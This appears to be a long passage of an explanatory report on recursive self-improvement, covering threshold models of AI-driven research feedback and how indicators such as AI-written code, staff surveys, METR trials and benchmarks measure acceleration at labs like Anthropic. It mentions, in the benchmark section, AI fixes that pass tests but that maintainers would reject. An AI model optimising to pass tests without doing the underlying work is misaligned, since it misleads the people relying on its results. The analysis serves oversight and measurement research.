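Suppose that in one laboratory a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace by 0.5% through the direct loop. The same gain makes models 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.5% to the pace. The loop through AI then contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 0.9. If efficiency has just taken 12 months to double, the next doubling will take about 12.9 months. In a second laboratory, better research agents raise the effect of each 1% of capability from 0.5% to 0.75%. The loop through AI contributes 0.6, the total is 1.1, and the next doubling after a 12-month one takes about 11.2 months. An observer would struggle to tell the two laboratories apart at this stage, but after ten doublings the first would be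 growing at half its original percentage rate and the second at twice its original rate.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because it contributes only by changing the elasticities. They roughly estimate that current AI research is below the threshold but getting closer.

The elasticities can also change as the work proceeds. Amdahl's law limits savings in cost as well as time. Once AI has made one part of training much cheaper, the parts it cannot improve make up most of the cost. The loop then weakens, and an acceleration that looked self-sustaining turns out to be what the economists call a growth spurt. Some components also have low ceilings. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can improve at most twofold.

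A loop can also be strong but narrow, because it needs only the capabilities that help with AI research, such as optimising code against a clear score. Efficiency gains could then accelerate while the broader abilities that matter to the economy improve at an ordinary pace, so someone looking for RSI in economic statistics might miss it.

The economic feedback loop, in which income from AI pays for more chips, can also push a company over the threshold. Because the test then involves several growing quantities, Cunningham and colleagues use the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix, a single number that summarises how strongly the quantities drive one another. In the example with a total of 0.9, suppose that a 1% gain in capability also raises the developer's income by 0.3%, and that the developer spends the extra income on training compute. If compute raises capability as much as efficiency does,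 the eigenvalue is about 1.02, so the company as a whole is above the threshold even though its research loops alone are below it.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches nearly the same condition, in a form familiar from epidemiology. It depends on three quantities. Gain is how much an extra unit of AI capability could raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way. Closure is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system. This differs from loop closure, because a laboratory with many human reviewers can have high closure in Burtsev's sense if they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently. Hardening is how much less productive research becomes with each added unit of capability, as the easy improvements run out.

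The speed of progress in this model is a product of three factors: a baseline that depends on staff and resources, the ease of finding improvements, and the boost from AI. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A small rise in capability then raises the logarithm of speed in proportion to closure × gain, and lowers it in proportion to hardening. Progress speeds up if the first effect is larger, which is the same as saying that

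R = (closure × gain) / hardening

is greater than 1. Burtsev calls R the recursive reproduction number.

The earlier example fits this formula too. On a logarithmic scale, a direct loop of 0.5 corresponds to hardening of 0.5, because each gain in efficiency raises the pace by only half of what steady percentage growth would need. The loop through AI supplied 0.4 at first and 0.6 later, so R is 0.8 and then 1.2, while the totals for the two loops were 0.9 and 1.1. Each laboratory falls on the same side of the threshold under both measures, but the values are not interchangeable, so anyone comparing estimates from different papers has to check which measure each paper uses.

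A self-amplifying phase can end by itself because hardening can increase as capability grows. Let x be capability, with x = 0 today and x = 1 the most the current research paradigm can deliver. Suppose closure × gain stays at 3 and hardening is 2/(1−x). At the start, hardening is 2 and R is 1.5. R falls to 1 at x = 1/3, where hardening is 3, and to 0.75 at x = 0.5, where hardening is 4.

Capability keeps rising throughout, but its growth is fastest at x = 1/3 and slows after that. If gains feed back without delay, the top speed in this example is only about 21% above the starting speed, so growth does amplify itself for a while but hardly explodes. If closure × gain were 15 instead of 3, the same formula would give a top speed almost 8,000 times the starting speed. Both cases start with R above 1, so we can infer very little about what happens next from the fact that a system is past the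 threshold. The outcome depends on how far above 1 R goes and how long it stays above 1.

The limit at x = 1 applies to one set of methods. A new architecture or training method could move the limit outwards, which would raise R again and might start another phase. Nobody knows how far the current methods are from their limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that the point at which such frictions begin in the automation of AI research is also still unknown.

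### Speed is a poor guide

In Burtsev's model, a regulator cannot identify the threshold by watching for unusually fast progress, because R does not include the baseline speed. A developer that doubles its effective research effort can move twice as fast with the same reproduction number, so fast progress is not sufficient evidence that R is above 1. Slow progress does not rule out an R above 1 either, since a laboratory with little compute could be above the threshold and still move slowly.

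Feedback below the threshold can also matter a great deal. Burtsev ran the model with made-up parameters and placed artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at x = 0.8. The model took 96 years to reach that level without feedback, and about 74 years with feedback that kept R below 1. A third run, in which R rose slightly above 1 for a time and then fell back, took about 25 years. These are not forecasts, because existing data do not determine the parameters, but they show that a rule aimed only at values of R above 1 would ignore some large effects.

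Crossing R = 1 would be hard to detect because the model has no jump there. Suppose one of two otherwise identical laboratories has a small lead in capability. The lead shrinks over time if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. Suppose also that without any feedback the lead would shrink to 37% of its size in a year, and that improvements take six months to feed back into research. Burtsev's equations then imply that the lead halves in about ten years if R is 0.9, and doubles in a little under eleven years if R is 1.1. In either case, a year of data would show almost no change in the lead.

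Delay also limits how fast the process can go. However many chips a laboratory has, a small lead can grow by a factor of at most R in each development cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can grow by at most 50% every six months. A compulsory waiting period between model generations would lengthen the cycle and slow this growth, but it would not change R. A rule that let fewer of an AI's changes through to the next model would lower closure, and so could bring R below 1.

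Looking at one laboratory at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that a gain at one laboratory produces a further gain of 0.7 there in the next cycle. Alone, the laboratory is below the threshold, as an initial gain of 1 leads to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. Now add a second laboratory with the same internal feedback, and suppose that each gain at one laboratory also produces a gain of 0.4 times its size at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. An initial gain of 1 at the first laboratory then leads to 0.7 there and 0.4 at the second, a total of 1.1. The total rises to 1.21 in the next cycle, so the two laboratories together are above the threshold even though each would be below it alone.

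Burtsev proves the general version, in which the eigenvalue of a matrix of these transfers replaces R. If the cross-feedback in the example fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the joint number would be 0.9. Secrecy between laboratories could therefore keep an industry below a threshold that it would cross if they were open with each other. An inspector who tested each company separately would find none above the threshold in either case.

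### Infinity and self-reference

Some researchers place the threshold where a model's capability becomes infinite by a fixed date. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, call this a singularity. They show that capability must become infinite if its growth rate is at least a constant times capability raised to a power above 1, and they give a formula for the latest date this can happen. For the last row of the table at the start of this section, the formula correctly gives 2. Cunningham and colleagues likewise reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, which is much stricter than the usual meaning.

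Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends on two simplifications. The first is that the speed of progress is a power of y. If the speed is y × log(y) instead, a system that starts at 2 reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. In this case y grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

The second simplification is that feedback happens continuously. Real AI development proceeds in rounds, and Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least a week, a year fits about 52 rounds, and 52 finite gains cannot add up to infinity. Progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, the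 faster researchers do it again in one year, then in six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The gain per round need not increase in such a case. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

This is a good reason to drop infinity as the threshold, but it doesn't affect the other conditions. The total elasticity and R are about whether growth speeds up, which can happen even when rounds have a fixed length.

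Other researchers have looked for the threshold in the structure of the machine. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. His design for a self-copying machine contained a description of itself, which the machine both followed as instructions and copied into the new machine. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an equivalent for AI, called the introspection threshold. A system past this threshold can simulate its own program for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and modify the program accordingly. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs able to simulate themselves in this way exist.

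Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system needs this structure to keep improving itself without human help. They find no evidence that current language models have it. They concede that having it would not guarantee better performance, which depends on how well the system judges and chooses its changes. They also concede that there is no single measure of a language model's complexity.

The conjecture is about a program that modifies itself, which is the narrowest reading of the "self" in self-improvement. A laboratory already stores its models' code and weights, so its engineers and agents can train a successor without any model holding a description of itself. Such a laboratory could have an R above 1 while every model in it was below the introspection threshold. A program could also inspect and rewrite itself perfectly but soon run out of improvements to make. Self-reference may matter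 for autonomy, but it does not determine whether progress accelerates.

### A single scale for capability

All the growth models described here represent AI capability, or some part of it, as one number. This is their weakest assumption, partly because real AI systems have uneven abilities. But even if everyone agreed on which of two systems was better, they could still disagree about how much better, and whether progress counts as accelerating can depend on that.

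Suppose one researcher's measure of capability doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. This is exponential growth, the boundary between fizzling and accelerating. A second researcher scores the same systems by the number of doublings and gets 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is steady progress with no sign of feedback. A third raises 2 to the power of the original score and gets 2, 4, 16 and 256, which is faster than exponential, even though all three measures rank the systems in the same order.

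Divergence to infinity would still occur after any such change of scale, as long as the new scale had no upper limit. This threshold therefore depends least on the choice of scale, but Ord gives good reasons not to expect it.

Claims about how fast capability grows depend on the scale used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so a steady rise on the index counts as exponential growth. Genewein and colleagues allow that exponential growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability. Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that machines will become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than people, a phrase that has a clear meaning only on a scale where "ten times as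 intelligent" is meaningful.

The elasticity model avoids the worst of this problem because its main condition concerns efficiency. Capability is only an intermediate quantity in the loop, the output of one step and the input to the next. If someone squares every capability score, the first elasticity in the example rises from 0.8 to 1.6 and the second falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the product is still 0.4. Efficiency is a ratio of amounts of compute, so "twice as efficient" has a definite meaning once the task is fixed.

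But the condition no longer describes intelligence. Ord says that similar models, in which efficiency determines how many AI workers the same chips can run, describe a "labour explosion", and suggests treating them as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. To conclude that capability accelerates too, Cunningham and colleagues need a further assumption about how efficiency turns into capability, and that assumption again depends on the choice of scale.

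Burtsev also starts from costs, defining capability as the average fall, on a logarithmic scale, in the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Burtsev calls this a local coordinate and does not offer it as a universal measure of intelligence. It works well for tasks that AI already does at high cost. Entirely new abilities are often the ones people worry about, but the measure handles them badly because a task that nobody could do at any price has no starting cost to compare with.

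Jafari and colleagues measure capability by how far a system's errors on a fixed set of benchmarks have fallen towards the lowest achievable level. This scale has an upper limit, so capability measured this way cannot go to infinity, although its rate of change still could. The example of the three researchers shows why rescaling the individual test results can change the estimate of feedback strength even when the results stay in the same order, although Jafari and colleagues claim that it cannot.

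The threshold is therefore coherent in theory for a quantity with a definite scale, such as efficiency at a stated task, once someone also specifies the system's boundary and which outside inputs stay constant. Then either each gain raises the percentage rate of later gains or it doesn't, and the value 1 separates the two cases. A laboratory can cross the threshold in either direction, more than once, and at any level of capability or autonomy. General capability has no equally definite threshold yet, because AI researchers have no agreed unit of intelligence, although they can count chips and measure the cost of a task.

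## What would make recursive self-improvement measurable?

Nobody can observe an elasticity directly. Companies and researchers observe indicators, such as lines of code, test scores and hours worked, and infer from them how strong the feedback is. An indicator can be accurate and still be no help in deciding whether a laboratory has crossed a threshold. To support a threshold, it should pass six tests:

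1. It tracks feedback, not just speed.
2. It has a fixed baseline. "Twice as fast" is meaningless until someone specifies the earlier period and the unit.
3. It separates AI's contribution from the effect of extra chips and staff.
4. It warns in time, while people can still act on it.
5. It resists gaming. Companies now gain from looking highly automated, but under a rule that restricted automation they would gain from looking less so.
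6. An outsider can check it without relying on the developer's word.

Tracking feedback is the hardest of these. Suppose AI makes the staff of one laboratory 4 times as productive, and the next model, though more capable, leaves that figure unchanged. At a second laboratory the figure is 1.5, but an equal gain in capability raises it to 1.8. The second laboratory has the stronger feedback, even though it gets less help from AI. Most published figures give only the total help, so they can't show this difference.

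### Counting code

The share of code written by AI is the simplest indicator to report. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% comes from software that classifies each line merged into the production codebase as Claude's or not. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because the software misses some of Claude's work, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code generated by other programs. The company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more by also counting scripts and experimental code. If a rule set a limit of 85%, Anthropic's compliance would depend on which of these two definitions the rule used.

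The share of code written by AI also cannot rise above 100%. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when each contributor was merging about 2.5 times as much code as before. Two quarters later, each contributor was merging 8 times as much, but the share had little room left to rise.

Code per engineer has no such ceiling. Anthropic counts the lines merged per person, including everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. Its essay gives two baselines for the eightfold increase, 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. The choice matters because output was flat until the end of 2024 but climbed during 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality.

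### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

Kwa (2026), in a note that some colleagues at METR disagree with, estimated how large the overstatement might be. Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI arrived. Under Cobb–Douglas, a standard economic formula, their output is then the amount of code to the power 0.5 times the amount of other work to the power 0.5. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

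Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and writing code faster does not give them more chips. Kwa uses a rough estimate from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour increases 2.8 times and compute stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

The new code may also use more lines for the same work. In a METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although the estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase in code is equivalent to a 4.4-fold increase, which gives about 2.1 times the output per researcher and 1.5 times the overall pace. By the same formulas, doubling the overall pace would require 3.5 times the output per researcher, and therefore about twelve times the code.

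Amdahl's law assumes that each project always needs the same amount of code. Under that assumption, staff could finish at most twice as many projects and so write at most twice as much code in total. Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much, so they must have found new uses for code.

The estimate depends heavily on how valuable those new uses are. Kwa assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time. They may also write it because it is easy and fun, as when people at METR built a tool that draws a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. In that case the estimate would be too high. It could also be too low, because it assumes that AI gives no help with work other than coding. A speedup of just 1.3 times in that work would raise output per researcher from 2.8 to 3.2 times. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5. Even if that is exactly right, it measures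 speed and does not show how much the next model will add.

### Staff surveys and agent hours

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

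The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which guards against a common way of overstating the benefit of AI. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The engineer may honestly report a 20-fold speedup. But if the dashboard was worth only two hours of work, the company has gained one hour, not 19.

Other errors are harder to prevent. Respondents have to imagine working without AI, which gets more difficult the longer they have used it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that novelty can make people overrate a tool, while familiarity may lead them to underrate it. Respondents may also leave out tasks that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of them as part of their job. Surveys are cheap and quick, so a company can repeat one for every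 new model, but outsiders cannot check the answers.

OpenAI calculates its figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday by adding up the running time of the coding agents in its research organisation and converting it into eight-hour days, so the figure does not depend on anyone's opinion. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the total as 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the time of agents that other agents started. But running time does not measure output. An agent that spends an hour stuck on a bug adds as much to the total as one that spends an hour fixing it, and a new model that did the same work in half the time would halve the figure.

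The figure also rises when a company spends more on compute. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at public prices, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher has the same problem. It reached a record in August, but the company notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of research to keep up with any of these measures.

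### METR's trials of AI assistance

A controlled trial compares work done with AI to work done without it, so nobody has to imagine the difference. METR ran its first trial of this kind from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

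The slowdown is out of date because it reflects the tools of early 2025. The developers' mistake still matters when reading surveys, because they thought the tools had sped up work they had just done, when the tools had slowed it down.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 newcomers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the real speedup was probably larger.

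The trial had lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable in its present form.

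A good trial is still the best way to isolate AI's contribution, but it gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, tasks that it assigns, and designs in which each developer either always or never uses AI. The last would reduce selection bias among tasks but increase it among developers.

### Testing the models

Benchmarks don't require anyone to stop using AI. Anthropic, for example, tests how fast each new model can make some training code run. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The task stays the same, so the baseline is fixed, but Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

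METR (2026) tested agents on code that had much less room for improvement. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and by March 2026 contributors had cut the time to about 86 seconds. METR estimated from interviews with two contributors that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then let agents spend more than $10,000 on the problem and calculated their expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below that horizon and less on budgets above it.

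The older models GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found only statistical noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the longest horizon was about $3,000, which yields a 1.2% improvement when spent on human work. Agents can therefore make a huge gain on an easy test but only a small one on code that experts have already refined. METR measured agents working alone, so people and agents together might do much better. The horizon could also mark a threshold of autonomy. If agents beat people at every budget, the curves for agents and people never cross. Many definitions would count frontier AI research as automated if that happened across the whole field.

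Time horizon covers a wider range of tasks. METR times skilled people on tasks of different lengths, has a model attempt the same tasks and estimates the length at which it succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon at a higher success rate, such as 99%, would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

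The baseline for time horizon moves when the tasks change. After METR (2026) updated its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. METR has to keep adding tasks because models keep reaching the limit of the old ones, and estimates near that limit are very rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

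The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Long time horizons on checkable tasks are therefore weak evidence that AI can choose a research direction.

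Horizons may also be much longer on benchmarks than in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from models' general benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own. Part of this gap may come from the inference, since Naam did not use METR's direct measurements.

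Combined indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, depend less on any one set of tasks. Researchers look for a rise in the number of points gained per year, but more training compute also raises the index. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope that implies about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which alone would add 9 or 10 points a year. To find AI's contribution, an analyst has to subtract the effects of compute and human research, and companies rarely publish figures for either.

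An index also gives a late warning, because its score can rise only after AI has sped up research, the research has produced a better model, and someone has tested that model. Outsiders can test released models, but not the ones companies use internally. Inside access does not fully solve this, since Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

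### Measuring the feedback itself

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using them together, because each has different weaknesses. Companies could use software to record how researchers divide their time between doing research and supervising AI. They could also report how they use their compute, what share of research spending goes to compute, and which actions AI may take without human approval. Headcount is a weaker signal, because people may become more valuable as AI improves, until full automation. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

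Several of the metrics measure oversight, such as how often defects in AI-written work get past human reviewers. These suit the definitions that base RSI on autonomy. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that someone still has to decide what value of these metrics indicates too much risk.

Cunningham and colleagues can derive such a value for feedback strength. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both roughly triple every year, so the ratio is about 1. The second, the increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch index, is unknown. The third, the effect of efficiency on the index, is about 6.5. For acceleration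 to sustain itself, the second number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to increase research effort by at least about 15%.

To see how close AI research is, the economists compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no speedup at the start of this period and use the fourfold gain reported in Anthropic's survey for the end. Productivity therefore rose by about 9% per point. An average of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold rise.

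That comparison is rough. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase. The threshold is just as uncertain. The economists cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that number changes, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below the 9%.

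Better data could narrow this range, so Cunningham and colleagues drew up a wish list of figures that companies could measure and feasibly publish:

| Unknown | What exists now | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year | Training compute of models since 2024 |
| Growth of research staff | Total headcount, up two- to threefold a year | Numbers of researchers and engineers by seniority |
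| Compute for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | Spending by research area over time |
| Compute for running AI researchers | Almost nothing | Spending by research area over time |
| Effect of more capable models on research | Surveys and counts of code | A controlled trial of the benefit from extra capability |
| Whether labour can replace compute | Inconclusive estimates | Experiments that vary a team's staff and compute |

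The most direct way to measure the missing number would be a trial comparing one model with its successor, because feedback depends on how much benefit the extra capability adds. METR compared work with and without AI, which measures the total benefit. Recruiting might be easier for a trial of two models, since developers would only have to give up the newest one. As a cheap substitute for measuring the last item on the list, the economists suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

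Spending and compute records are harder to manipulate than survey answers, and an auditor could check them. But the formula for the return to research is valid only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect growth to stay steady if RSI takes hold, so the estimate would become less reliable just as the threshold approached.

None of the indicators passes all six tests:

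| Indicator | Tracks feedback | Fixed baseline | Isolates AI's contribution | Warns in time | Resists gaming | Outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | No | Partly | No | Yes, until it nears 100% | No | No |
| Code per engineer | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Staff surveys | Only if repeated for each model | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Agent workdays per human workday | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
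| Controlled trials | Only if they compare successive models | Yes | Yes | Slowly | Mostly | Yes |
| Research benchmarks | No | Yes, until saturated | Partly | Yes | Partly | If the tasks are public |
| Time horizon | No | Partly | No | Its level does, its growth rate does not | Partly | For released models |
| Growth rate of a combined index | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | For released models |
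| Research effort gained per index point | Yes | Partly | If companies publish the data | Unproven | Partly | Only with company records |

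## How strongly is AI speeding up AI research today?

The best measurement so far comes from a study METR conducted inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using the working time of roughly two and a half people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use to find out whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment that METR published on 5 November. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the data included scores for unreleased models, although METR had only limited access to those models and to Anthropic's internal systems.

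METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and usually a checkable answer. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Accounts of the assessment differ on the baseline. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), compares the current pace with that of a year earlier. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares it with the previous twelve months. If progress was already speeding up during 2025, a later baseline would give a smaller ratio, so "twice as fast" means something slightly different in each account.

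### The benchmark scores

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval does not account for the uncertainty from the analyst's choices. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. It fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

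Unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate, from the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, was about 1.7. In the public data alone, the acceleration could look like a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change in the trend before or after it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had acknowledged that the Mythos result might be a fluke, since one data point should barely change an estimate of the trend.

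A company can get a jump from one unusually large model, but feedback from AI into AI research should keep the slope steep afterwards. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment on LessWrong, redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old slope also fits quite well. The commenter accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone. On this reading, progress has still sped up lastingly, but by a factor smaller than 1.9.

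Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, and METR is unsure how well they reflect broader abilities. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that pass the tests in one version of SWE-bench. A constant gap between passing tests and producing acceptable work would not affect the estimate, which compares two rates of improvement on the same scale. The estimate would be too high only if the gap had grown, for instance because newer models had improved more at passing tests than at the underlying work.

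### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2.

No experiment could isolate AI's share of the acceleration, because there is no comparable company working without AI to measure Anthropic against. METR had to rule out other causes and judge what was left. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also had headcount data, interviews, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and measurements from different stages of training. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can therefore see the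 80% figure and the kinds of evidence behind it, but not how METR reasoned from the evidence to the figure.

The attribution applies to autumn 2026. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and there are precedents for that. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability, tested how well each predicted data not used in the fitting, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed to be driving it. A new training method can make an index rise faster whether people or AI came up with it. But reasoning models were already common by the end of METR's baseline period, so their arrival is unlikely to explain much of the later doubling.

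Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material was confidential and could help competitors move faster. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

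Competitors could learn from such data, but the estimates of algorithmic progress are also the first item on Cunningham and colleagues' list of data they wanted for calculating feedback strength. Anthropic has these estimates, or something close to them, and METR has seen them.

METR disclosed some other limits on its independence. Halfway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. None of this suggests that the estimate is biased in a particular direction, but readers have to rely on METR's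 judgement more than METR would like. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra estimates how much by working backwards from the doubling.

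AI capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half a unit of progress. If overall progress doubles to two units while training compute grows as before, algorithms have to supply 1.5 units, three times as much as they did. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of the progress, they have to supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra's own range is about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

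Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If compute for experiments grows as usual, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive to make discovery 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so labour has to keep getting more productive to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the productivity factor for the present is 10, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12.

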